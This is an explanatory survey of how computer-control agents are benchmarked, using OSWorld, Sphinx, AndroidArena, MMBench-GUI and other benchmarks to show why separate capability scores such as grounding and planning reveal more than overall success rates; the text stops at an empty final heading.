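# Evaluating Computer-Control Agents by Separate Capabilities

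## What a computer-control agent does and what its success rate leaves out

A computer-control agent is software that operates a computer or phone on someone's behalf, using the same screen, mouse, keyboard or touch surface a person would use. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the work finished. The agent consists of a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, and other software that shows the model the screen and carries out the actions it chooses.

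Researchers mostly grade agents by success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes in full. Success rate is useful because users want finished tasks, but it is a poor guide to what needs fixing. An agent scores zero on a task whether it misunderstood the request or understood it and then clicked slightly off target.

### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 automatically graded tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop. In one of the simpler tasks, shown in a review of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, a LibreOffice presentation is open on the screen and the instruction reads: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

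The agent starts with that instruction and a view of the screen, which can be a screenshot, accessibility text, or both. Accessibility text is the operating system's text description of the elements on the screen. With only a screenshot, the model has to locate the slide thumbnails from the pixels.

The model then chooses an action. In OSWorld, it writes a short piece of Python code, such as a command to click the point 300 pixels across and 540 down. After each action, the software shows the model the new screen. In a sensible attempt, the model would click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift and click the last one, then open the menu and choose the command that duplicates slides.

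In OSWorld, the agent can end a task with one of two special actions, which declare the task either done or impossible. Declaring it impossible is correct for the roughly 8% of tasks that Epoch AI counts as impossible by design. An agent that does neither continues until it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments. The recorded sequence of screens and actions is called the trajectory.

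At the end, a verifier (a program or judge) decides whether the agent completed the task by inspecting the state of the machine. For the slide task, it would check whether the file contains the right slides in the right order. The steps the agent took do not affect the grade.

That leaves several quite different ways to fail:

- **Goal understanding** is working out from the instruction what the user wants to be true at the end. An agent that duplicates only the last slide has got this wrong.
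- **Planning** is choosing and ordering the steps towards the goal, including knowing when to stop. An agent might duplicate both slides correctly, carry on, and duplicate them again.
- **Grounding** is turning an intended step into the right element or screen position. Here the agent means to click the last thumbnail and hits the one above it.
- **Instruction following** is obeying the rules for how to act and answer. If the model describes the correct click in an English sentence when the software expects code, nothing happens.

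All four attempts leave the wrong slides in the file and score zero. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, point out that a failure can start in the foundation model, in the software that manages what the model sees, or in the environment, where a slow application may produce a misleading screenshot. They add that a pass doesn't prove the agent understood the screen throughout, since it may have made a mistake that didn't affect the result. An agent can also pass inefficiently. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) records Claude Opus 5 completing every subgoal while sometimes taking over 50 steps on irrelevant actions. A subgoal is an intermediate state that a task requires and that an evaluator can check separately.

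### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing a ten-step task is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a six-step task, the median length in OSWorld according to Epoch AI, the chance is about 74%.

The assumptions behind this calculation break down on very long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents a successor benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task when limited to one call per step. At 95% reliability per call, the chance of getting all 318 right would be less than one in ten million, yet Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks. Either it gets about 99.4% of its calls right, or it makes more mistakes and repairs some of them. Both are probably partly true, and the success rate doesn't show how much each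 contributes.

Success rates do fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, while no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but long tasks also give an agent more to keep track of, so the decline doesn't measure per-step error alone.

Capabilities multiply in the same way as steps. Take two invented agents, and let each score be the chance that the capability holds up for a whole task:

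| | Goal understanding | Planning | Grounding | Product | Product if grounding rises to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Agents A and B both succeed about 40% of the time. Six months of work on grounding would double B's success rate but barely change A's. A team that knew only the success rate couldn't tell which agent it had.

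Multiplying the scores assumes that the capabilities fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. A crowded, unfamiliar application could easily make planning and grounding fail together, which would make both products inaccurate, but B would still gain far more than A. A can't succeed more often than it plans well, so better grounding can't raise its success rate above 0.50. The improved B has failure rates of 5%, 10% and 5%, so it succeeds on at least 80% of tasks even if no two of those failures fall on the same task.

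Recovery is the bigger problem. An agent can make a grounding error, such as missing a button, then notice that nothing happened, click again and complete the task. If B did this often, its real success rate would be well above 0.40, and better grounding would raise it by less than the table shows.

To tell A from B, an evaluator needs a capability profile, which is the set of a model's scores on the separate capabilities. The scores can come from an isolated test, which tests one capability outside a full task, or from an in-run measure, which is computed from what the agent did during full tasks. In a replacement test, the evaluator instead swaps or perfects one part of the agent and holds the rest fixed to see how much success improves.

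### Where the success rates stand

In 2024 the best model on OSWorld completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. Pillai and colleagues report that by July 2026 leading agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version from July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August, lists an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without accessibility text or a separate channel for code. That run allowed 100 steps per task, while the 2024 experiments allowed 15, so not all of the rise comes from better models.

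OSWorld 2.0 is much harder than the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for the original, and involve applications such as email, banking and office software. In one task, the agent files an expense claim from scattered receipts while a new email changes what the claim should contain. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which determine two scores. Epoch AI defines full completion ("binary accuracy") as the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. An agent that passes 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets a partial score of 0.74 on that task but does not count as completing it. Most checkpoints are ordinary programs, but an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels trajectories or their results, supplies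 11.53% of the total score.

When the benchmark was released in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 20.6% full completion and a 54.8% partial score. By early December, the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, showed a full-completion rate more than twice as high. In *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, Zeeb (2026) repeats Anthropic's own figures for Claude Fable 5.1, but these can't be compared with earlier results because they come from an August revision of the tasks.

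| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August tasks) | 41.7% | 77.9% | Zeeb |

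The two Opus 5 entries have the same effort setting and the same tools, and Snorkel AI gives no reason for the 13-point gap in full completion. One possible reason is that the top entry leaves out some tasks. Its 44.33% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108 (48 tasks would be 44.44%), but it does match 43 out of 97. The board has no GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, so its first place isn't necessarily the state of the art.

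Some reports mix partial scores with full completion rates. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, credits an agent called Sai with a 73% "success rate" and infers that roughly three-quarters of such tasks could run without human intervention. The article compares this with 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the vendor Steel notes in its list of results that Sol's score of about 62.6% is partial. In Snorkel AI's run, Sol fully completed 27.34% of the tasks. If Sai's 73% is also partial, as the comparison suggests, Sai probably completed closer to a third of the tasks, since Claude Opus 5, at a lower effort setting, has a partial score of 73.11% and completes 33.33%. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement is almost certainly partial too, since the announcement compares it with 65.7% for Sol.

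A partial score measures how far an agent got, but not what stopped it. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had nearly the same partial score (49.5% and 49.1%), but GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that need visual and spatial precision (51.2% against 43.9%), and Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where the agent had to know when to pause and ask the user (52.0% against 43.1%). The second gap is based on six tasks and equals about half a task's worth of credit. Each of these tasks also needs several capabilities at once, so the gaps are only weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

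The reasons for failure have also changed. Xie and colleagues attributed the 2024 failures mainly to grounding and to ignorance of how applications work. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that handle individual actions well but forget stated constraints, miss information that arrives halfway through a task, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. Researchers had to examine the trajectories to learn this, because the reasons can't be inferred from success rates of 12.24% on the first benchmark and 20.6% on the second.

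### What else goes into an OSWorld score

Even a success rate on short tasks measures more than skill with an interface. For Epoch AI's review, one reviewer inspected every OSWorld task and another checked a random sample. They found that about 15% need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In another 30% or so, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would work through the cells in the spreadsheet program, but a model that codes well can write a script. The reviewers also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet-editing packages in the middle of a task. A model's score can therefore rise because it writes better scripts, even if its grounding hasn't improved.

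About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, including wrong reference answers and verifiers that are too strict or too lax. About 10% depend on live websites, which change. The July 2025 revision altered most of the instructions, and the maintainers had changed another 10% by the time of the review, when the best score was still just under 70%. Some of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from repairs to broken tasks. If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, a score of 90.2% is about as high as the benchmark can usefully measure, although some of the faulty tasks have lax verifiers, which raise scores instead of lowering them.

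Epoch AI also found many instructions moderately ambiguous, and was surprised how often working out the intended meaning seemed to be the hardest part of the task. One instruction is to right-align the first textbox on one slide, center it on the next, and left-align it on the last. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the three slides the "first textbox" belongs to a group of boxes. One reviewer thought the task hopelessly ambiguous. The other guessed that it meant the text in the topmost box of each group, which was what the verifier checked. An agent that moved the boxes instead would fail even if it made every click accurately.

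## Choosing the capabilities and deciding where one ends

An evaluator building a capability profile has to choose which capabilities to include, and researchers haven't agreed on a list. Most benchmarks don't tie performance to specific capabilities. In *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots and found only 15 with a measure that does. None of the 23 in their multimodal-agent group, which includes OSWorld 2.0, scores planning separately.

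The choice of capabilities limits which weaknesses an evaluation can identify. If no score covers knowing when to stop, an agent that finishes a task and then spoils the result by continuing will seem to have some other weakness.

### Sphinx's five capabilities

Sphinx is a benchmark that tests five capabilities separately in agents that operate Android apps. In *Beyond Pass or Fail*, Ran, Li and colleagues (2025) built it around 458 full tasks, 244 of which represent what ordinary users want done. To collect these, they worked with developers and testers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They chose 17 categories of app, then 100 popular apps that either need no login or accept a Gmail account without a CAPTCHA. For each core function of an app, they wrote a goal, carried it out themselves and recorded the steps, which average 5.88 per task.

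The other 214 tasks are tests that engineers run daily on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app with over a billion monthly users. Three quality-assurance engineers reran the tests to make sure they didn't depend on server settings or the state of an account. If a test had a requirement document, the agent received it as its instruction. No model in the study completed any of these tasks, which average 11.01 steps, use more specialized language, and require the agent to reach a function by a specified path.

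Alongside the full tasks, each capability has its own test:

| Capability | What the model receives | Correct answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | A written question about what an instruction means | The right option, or yes/no | 445 |
| App knowledge | A written question about what an app can do | The right option, or yes/no | 445 |
| Planning | The actions so far and the current screen | "Continue" before the last step, "stop" at the end | 1,434 |
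| Grounding | A screen and a one-line instruction, such as "click the search icon" | The right element and action | 457 |
| Instruction following | An order to reply in an exact format | A reply in that format | 141 |

App knowledge means knowing an app's functions and how to use them. A lack of it wasn't among the four ways to fail at the slide task. The full runs add two scores for instruction following, the share of actions that repeat earlier ones and the share in the wrong format.

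The planning items seem to come only from the user tasks. Exactly 244 of them have "stop" as the answer, one for each user task, and dividing the 1,434 items by 244 tasks gives the same average of 5.88 steps. A model could therefore get a good planning score without being tested on any task as long as a WeChat test.

### How other benchmarks divide the work

Sphinx's list follows the stages of operating an app. In *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based the list for AndroidArena, an earlier phone benchmark, on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. They split a classic reinforcement learning algorithm into four parts, which became understanding (reading the surroundings), reasoning (choosing the next action), exploration (trying something new) and reflection (learning from experience).

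*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers nine text-only environments, including a simulated household, an online shop and spreadsheets. *MMAU* (Yin, Bai and colleagues at Apple, 2024) instead uses 3,220 fixed prompts about tool use, coding and mathematics, because the random feedback in live environments makes results hard to reproduce. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has four levels of difficulty, an idea borrowed from the levels used for self-driving cars.

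| Benchmark | Source | What it scores | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphinx | Ran and colleagues | Goal understanding, app knowledge, planning, grounding, instruction following | Mostly isolated tests |
| AndroidArena | Xing and colleagues | Understanding, reasoning, exploration, reflection | Full runs and repeated attempts |
| AgentBoard | Ma and colleagues | Memory, planning, world modeling, self-reflection, grounding, spatial navigation | Full runs, with a rating of how much each environment demands each skill |
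| MMAU | Yin and colleagues | Understanding, reasoning, planning, problem-solving, self-correction | 20 offline tasks, some of which swap one model for another |
| MMBench-GUI | Wang and colleagues | Understanding a screen, grounding, tasks in one app, tasks across apps | Isolated tests for screen understanding and grounding, full runs for the rest |

Some of these entries combine several capabilities. MMBench-GUI has 3,582 questions about screenshots and 3,574 grounding items, but its 719 single-app tasks and 248 multi-app tasks require all the capabilities at once. If a model does well on the isolated tests and badly on the full tasks, the cause could be poor planning, poor memory, or stopping at the wrong time.

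MMAU uses the same experiment to test both reasoning and planning, and the two scores are within about three points of each other for 16 of its 18 models, so the second score adds very little. AgentBoard has a similar problem with its six skill scores, because six of the nine environments have the top rating for grounding. A model that does better in most environments will probably do better on most skills too, whatever the reason, and GPT-4 came first on all six skills.

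An evaluator can also start from observed failures instead of a theory of what agents do. *ECHOES* (2026) examined failed runs by screen-operating agents and found that wrong clicks and mistakes about filter settings were among the most common errors. It then introduced seven diagnostic tasks about reading screens and tracking changes between them. Basing tests on observed failures makes them relevant to current agents, but the list may need rewriting once those agents improve.

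It is useful to divide results by software as well as by capability. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also compares agents built on Gemini, Kimi and Seed models by software. All three were steadier in Chrome and the code editor VS Code than in the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird. A single grounding score averaged over those programs would hide that difference.

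### The same word for different measurements

Two benchmarks' scores may not be comparable even when they use the same word for a capability. The table below shows under which capability each of three benchmarks records the same mistakes.

| What goes wrong | Sphinx | AndroidArena | AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes an action in the wrong format | Instruction following | Understanding | Grounding |
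| It chooses the wrong button | Grounding, if the instruction named the button | Reasoning | No separate score if the action is valid |
| It repeats an action | Instruction following | Exploration | No separate score |
| It doesn't notice that the task is finished | Planning | Reasoning | No separate score |

AgentBoard's grounding score is the percentage of valid actions, meaning those the environment can execute. Clicking the wrong button is valid if the button exists, but Sphinx and MMBench-GUI count the same click as a grounding error. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of phone planners, uses the term in a third sense. Its "parameter grounding" concerns the arguments of an action, such as the details that go into a command.

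An older result from AgentBoard shows how much this matters. Only 58.9% of the actions of Text-Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, were valid, compared with 75.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Yet their overall results were fairly close, with success rates of 16.2% and 19.7% and average progress of 37.2% and 41.4%. Ma and colleagues concluded that Text-Davinci-003 made up for its invalid actions with better planning and other skills.

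In three environments, Text-Davinci-003's share of valid actions was more than 30 points below its rival's, and it trailed in progress by 9 to 34 points. In the other six, it was ahead in progress by about 4 points on average. Invalid actions probably did hurt it where they were common, and the near tie comes from averaging the two groups together. An invalid action also doesn't have to ruin a run, because AgentBoard returns an error message and lets the agent try again.

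The meaning of "planning" varies just as much. Sphinx's planning test covers only the decision to continue or stop, so a model can pass it without producing any steps of a plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes breaking a goal into parts, choosing tools, reasoning about constraints and recognizing impossible tasks. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat judging whether a task has succeeded as a separate capability called "Verify", so Sphinx's test would probably count there instead of under planning. They found explicit tests of Verify in only 3 of their 64 benchmarks. Sphinx isn't among the 64, so the true number of benchmarks with such tests is higher.

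Two planning scores are comparable only if they come from comparable tests. Before comparing models across benchmarks, an evaluator should check what each model received and what counted as correct.

### When a capability deserves its own score

A capability is worth scoring separately if it meets three conditions:

1. It has its own input and a correct answer.
2. Finding that answer makes few demands on the other capabilities.
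3. Failing calls for a different remedy.

Grounding meets the first condition easily. The input is a screen and an instruction, and the answer is an element or an area of the screen. Reflection in AndroidArena has more trouble. It relies on Reflexion, a method in which a model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and then tries again. The score adds up the change in success rate after each of K attempts:

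Reflexion@K = (SR₁ − SR₀) + (SR₂ − SR₁) + … + (SR_K − SR_{K−1}) = SR_K − SR₀

The terms in between cancel, leaving the final success rate minus the initial one. Any benefit from retrying alone therefore counts as reflection. To test for this, Xing and colleagues reran failed tasks without the written reflections and found that Reflexion did no better than these reruns. GPT-4's gain seems to have come from the extra attempts.

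The second condition is hard to meet fully, because a model has to read the question and give its answer in some form. In Sphinx, Llama3-8B scored 0.2% on grounding with text descriptions of the screen, but 66.7% after another model repaired the format of its answers, so the low score was mostly a failure to follow instructions. MMBench-GUI has a milder version of this problem. Its basic instructions describe how an element looks and where it is, while its advanced ones describe what it does, as in "search some latest posts", so the model has to work out the element's purpose before it can find it.

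Changing only the input can help to separate two capabilities. *ECHOES* separates reading a screen from remembering it by scoring a model with direct visual input and again with only the text notes it has made. The difference is the "perception–memory fidelity gap":

G = max(0, S^V − S^M)

Here S^V is the score with visual input and S^M is the score from notes. A model with 0.90 and 0.60 has a gap of 0.30, so it does worse when it has to rely on its notes. It may have left out a detail or written it down ambiguously, and the gap doesn't show which.

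The third condition is that the score must be useful. For format errors, Ran and colleagues suggest software that forces the output into the right form. For grounding, they suggest repairing and enriching the descriptions of screen elements, combining text with images, or training on more interface data. These fixes require different work, so a team needs to know which problem it has.

Repeated actions also have their own remedy. AndroidArena added a note to GPT-4's prompt saying how many times it had already seen the current screen and taken each action there. In the Camera app, where GPT-4 repeated itself most, this improved the success rate by as much as 27%. This is decent evidence that repetition deserves a separate score, although AndroidArena tried the remedy on only one app.

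Sometimes a capability needs to be divided further. In *StepBench* (2026), a planning benchmark, the models Command A and Qwen3 14B have almost the same share of valid full plans (67.4% and 66.2%). They are also close at putting steps in order (44.3% and 45.3%), but Command A is far better at supplying a missing step (59.1% against 24.9%). An evaluator who wants to know why an agent skips steps would miss the most useful difference if planning had only one score. But each extra division needs enough test items to give a reliable score, and it helps only if someone would act on the result.

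### What overlapping capabilities cost

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their four dimensions are "not mutually independent". For example, an agent can't reason its way to the best action unless it has understood the screen.

Suppose an agent overlooks a small label showing that a setting is already on. It taps the switch, which turns the setting off, then tries several other buttons and returns to the same switch. Its reasoning score falls because it chose wrong actions, and its exploration score falls because it repeated itself. But the original mistake was in reading the screen, so training the model to explore more would not fix it. The understanding score may not reflect that mistake, because two of its three measures count badly formatted and unavailable actions, and the agent made neither.

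Overlap also makes uniformly low scores hard to interpret. LLaMA2 models were weak on all four AndroidArena dimensions. In MMAU, too, models that did badly on one capability tended to do badly on the others, which Yin and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the models' design or training. The strong models did about equally well on everything, which the researchers took as a sign that the capabilities depend on one another. They also say that compound capabilities are hard to separate with their tests. The scores alone therefore can't show whether weak models are weak at everything or whether one basic fault lowers every score.

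To check whether low scores reflect separate weaknesses, evaluators can fix the most basic fault and measure again, as Ran and colleagues did when they repaired the answer formats. If the other scores recover, that fault was lowering them.

### One task, five test items

In one failure in Sphinx, an agent called AppAgent had to tap "Continue" on a permission request before using a tip calculator app. It correctly described the request and wrote that it was tapping the button, but tapped the blank area next to the button and got stuck.

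Suppose the full task was to work out a 20% tip on a $45 bill. These invented items follow the format of Sphinx's tests:

| Capability | What the model receives | Question or instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | The task instruction | Should the user end up with an installed app, a tip amount or a paid bill? | A tip amount |
| App knowledge | The type of app | Can a tip calculator work out a tip from a bill and a percentage? | Yes |
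| Planning | The instruction, a record that the agent has opened the app, and the permission screen | Continue or stop? | Continue |
| Grounding | The permission screen | Tap the "Continue" button | Any point inside the button |
| Instruction following | No screen and no task | Respond with 'click [7]' | Exactly that text |

AppAgent's written output suggests that it would have had little trouble with the planning item but would have failed the grounding item. The other three items would help rule out other explanations.

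The planning item is very easy because a model can answer "continue" without knowing what to do next. A harder version would ask for the remaining steps: accept the request, enter 45, set the tip to 20%, read the result and stop. That would test much more of what people mean by planning, but it would be harder to grade. Setting the percentage before entering the bill works just as well, so the grader would have to accept more than one order.

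### Three ways of measuring

All five items in the table are isolated tests. They take few resources to run, every model gets the same questions, and most have a clear answer. Their weakness is that the situations are tidy. Sphinx's planning items, for example, use steps from recorded tasks, whereas an agent in the middle of a real run may have to judge its progress after several mistakes of its own.

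In-run measures cover those messier situations. An evaluator can count how often the agent's taps miss, how many of its actions have the wrong format, or how often it repeats itself. These counts are more realistic, but they mix causes together. If AppAgent tapped the same blank spot ten times, Sphinx would count the repetition as a failure of instruction following, even though the original problem was grounding. An agent stuck on the permission screen also never reaches the number pad, so the run provides no evidence about whether it could have used the pad.

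Another in-run approach is to label each failed run with a cause. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, uses the labels planning, grounding, a mixture of the two, execution or tooling, environment or evaluator, and unknown. The mixed label is sensible because some failures have two causes.

In MMAU's replacement tests, one model writes a high-level plan for a problem without giving away the solution, and a second model uses the plan to solve the problem. The researchers compare planners by varying the first model and keeping the second fixed, and compare solvers by doing the reverse.

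With high-quality plans, the model Command R went from solving 8.21% of mathematics problems to solving 33.33%. Part of such a gain may come from working in two stages, since GPT-4o improved from 53.4% to 61.2% when it wrote its own plan first. A fair test of a plan from another source should therefore compare it with the model's own plan rather than with no plan.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* applies a similar idea to phones. The agent attempts a task with only the instruction, then again with a short list of subgoals in its prompt. A model writes the list from the instruction without seeing the app, so the agent still has to find and carry out every step. If the agent succeeds only with the list, help with planning made a difference. The researchers point out that a different sensible list might not have worked.

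For the tip calculator, an isolated test would show whether the model can locate "Continue" on a clean screenshot, and repeated full runs would show how often it misses the button in practice. The evaluator could then tap the button for the agent and let it carry on. If the agent finished the calculation, only the missed tap had stopped it, but if it got stuck again, fixing the tap alone wouldn't have been enough.

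## Testing whether a model understands the goal and follows its instructions

An evaluator can test goal understanding and instruction following without running a full task, because both depend on text the model receives before it acts, which contains the user's request and the rules the agent's software adds about how to act and answer. But older written tests are too easy for strong models, and some of their scores mostly reflect whether the answers were in the right format.

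### Writing the questions

Suppose the request is "Move my 3 pm meeting with Dana to Thursday." A good multiple-choice item asks what the calendar should contain afterwards:

- A. One meeting with Dana, on Thursday at 3 pm
- B. Two meetings with Dana, one on the original day and one on Thursday
- C. The original meeting, plus an email asking Dana about Thursday
- D. No meeting with Dana

Each wrong option matches a mistake an agent could plausibly make. An agent that creates a new event without deleting the old one leaves the calendar in state B, and one that reads "move" as "ask to move" ends up with C. If the wrong options were absurd, a model could pick A without understanding the request. The question covers only the result, not the steps, because choosing the steps is planning.

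Yes/no items are quicker to write and suit app knowledge, for example "Can a calendar app change the date of an existing event?" But people tend to write questions about functions that exist, so "yes" is often the right answer. If 70% of the answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%. An even split fixes this, provided the "no" items are believable. App knowledge also goes out of date quickly because developers move and remove functions, so an item about a particular app needs a version number.

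### Correcting for guessing

A model that guesses at random gets half of the yes/no items right and a quarter of the items with four options. The standard correction puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at one:

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Here p is the share of correct answers and g is the share expected from guessing, which is 1/m for m options. For a mixed test, g is the average of 1/m over all the items. GPT-4o got 91.7% on Sphinx's goal questions. Corrected for guessing, that score would be 83.4% if every item were yes/no and 88.9% if every item had four options. Sphinx mixes the two types, and Ran and colleagues report uncorrected scores.

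The formula is accurate only if a model either can identify the correct answer or picks at random. Models often answer in other ways, such as ruling out two options and guessing between the rest, or favoring a particular letter. Asking each question several times with the options shuffled will reveal a preference for a letter. Scoring the "yes" and "no" items separately will reveal a tendency to agree.

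The first level of MMBench-GUI, which asks questions about screenshots, uses a different adjustment. Wang and colleagues multiply the score for each correct answer by (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of options, so a correct answer scores 0.75 with four options and 0.83 with six. This doesn't remove the benefit of guessing. On four-option questions, random answers would still score about 19% on average, and perfect answers would score only 75%.

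The scores therefore look lower than they should. InternVL3-72B leads on the easy questions with 79.15%, which under this formula means it answered about 95% or more of them correctly. The published formula and numbers don't quite match, though, because the model's score on the easy iPhone and iPad questions is 83.57%, slightly above the formula's maximum of 83.33% with six options, the most the question writer was told to use.

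### Checking the questions

MMBench-GUI is a useful example of how to produce many questions quickly. Claude 3.7 wrote an easy, a medium and a hard question for each of 1,194 screenshots, along with an answer and an explanation for each question. OpenAI's o4-mini then checked every item and corrected the faulty ones, o3 repeated the review, and people inspected a sample.

The reviewing models had to confirm that the screenshot alone was enough to answer the question, that exactly one option was correct, and that the wrong options were plausible. They also rejected questions that gave away the app's name. The same procedure would work for questions about goals, with the request in place of the screenshot.

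Claude 3.7 scored only 39.08% on the easy questions, which it had written itself, while GPT-4o scored 60.16%. This result should have prompted a closer look. The reviewers may have changed many of the answers, or Claude may have replied in a format that the grading software parsed incorrectly. Wang and colleagues do report that they couldn't reliably extract answers from some models' output. Reading a few dozen of the Claude answers marked wrong would probably show why it scored so low.

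Two further checks take little effort. People can answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key, which exposes errors in the key and questions with two defensible answers. The evaluator can also test models on the questions with the request or screenshot removed. If models still do much better than chance, the options give the answer away.

### What Sphinx's questions found

Ran and colleagues wrote Sphinx's 445 goal questions and 445 app questions by hand. Some models' answers were badly formatted, so the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V2, fix the formatting and then graded the answers again.

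| Model | Goals, raw | Goals, repaired | Apps, raw | Apps, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 91.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.9% | 89.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 89.7% | 89.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 84.7% | 84.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 57.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 40.4% | 86.3% | 64.7% | 90.1% |

These models are now old, and the questions were already too easy for them. After repair, all nine models tested scored between 84.7% and 91.9% on goals. With 445 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about three points, so the top five models were practically tied.

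The questions also didn't measure whatever made some of these models much better agents than others. Llama3-70B and GPT-4-Turbo scored about the same on the goal questions, but when given text descriptions of the screen, Llama3-70B completed 4.5% of the user tasks and GPT-4-Turbo completed 31.1%. A high score on such questions is good evidence that a model can interpret a clear request, but it rules out few other reasons the model might fail as an agent.

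### When format errors lower other scores

Qwen-VL-Plus understood about as many requests as Llama3-8B, but more than half of its correct answers were lost to bad formatting. An evaluator who looked only at the raw scores would wrongly conclude that it misunderstood most requests. Bad formatting also lowered its grounding score.

If DeepSeek-V2 saw the question while repairing an answer, it could have replaced a wrong answer with the right one, since it scored 89.9% on the goal questions itself. It is safer to give the repairing model only the original output and the list of permitted answers, and to let it report when the output contains no answer. Evaluators can test the repairing model by giving it well-formatted wrong answers, which it should leave unchanged.

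For MMBench-GUI, Wang and colleagues instead used regular expressions, search patterns that can pick out, say, a single letter at the end of a reply. A search pattern can't solve the question itself, but the benchmark's code allows a different parser for each model, and a model whose parser is carelessly written will lose points.

Which score to report depends on how it will be used. If the real agent will have the same prompt and parser, the raw score is the relevant one, because an answer the software can't read has no effect. In a capability profile, goal understanding should use the repaired score, because format errors already count under instruction following and the raw score would count them twice. Readers need both scores when they differ by more than the margin of error, as they do for both Qwen models but not for GPT-4o.

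### Sphinx's three measures of instruction following

Sphinx's three scores for instruction following are all failure rates, so lower is better. One is the error rate on the 141 short prompts in the isolated test, and the other two come from full runs.

| Model | Malformed actions | Errors on short prompts | Repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
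| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2.4% | 0.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 11.9% | 73.8% | 58.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 33.0% | 100.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 82.8% | 77.3% | No usable score |
| Llama3-8B | 97.6% | 31.2% | No usable score |

Every model with a usable repetition score repeated itself about half the time, which is suspicious because some completed several times as many tasks as others. One reason for the similarity may be that the prompt banned repeating *erroneous* actions, but Ran and colleagues measure the share of repeated actions of any kind. An agent that swipes five times to reach the bottom of a list repeats itself four times without doing anything wrong.

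Repeated misses of the same button also count as repeated actions, and one run that gets stuck this way adds more repeats than several short successful runs. A better measure would count only repeats of an action that has already failed on the same screen. Even then, the evaluator would have to check whether the agent could tell that the action had failed.

Another problem with the short prompts is that a model's rate of format errors on them can differ sharply from its rate in full runs. Ran and colleagues observe that most models, six of the eight, made fewer format errors on the short prompts. Llama3-70B and Qwen-VL-Max made far more. Llama3-70B got the format right for two-thirds of its actions in full runs but for none of the 141 short prompts.

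Failing every item suggests a single habit more than a general inability. A typical prompt reads "Respond with 'input [123] [some text]'". A model that copied the quotation marks, or began with a polite sentence, could fail all 141 items for that reason alone. The prompts in full runs also describe the available actions in detail, which may have helped. The short test separated the four reliable models from the four unreliable ones, but its ranking of the unreliable ones was misleading, because Llama3-8B did best of those four on the short prompts and worst in full runs.

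A better way to test format in isolation would be to start with a prompt from a real run and keep its description of the actions. The evaluator could then shorten the history or remove other rules and see when errors start.

### What enforced output formats changed

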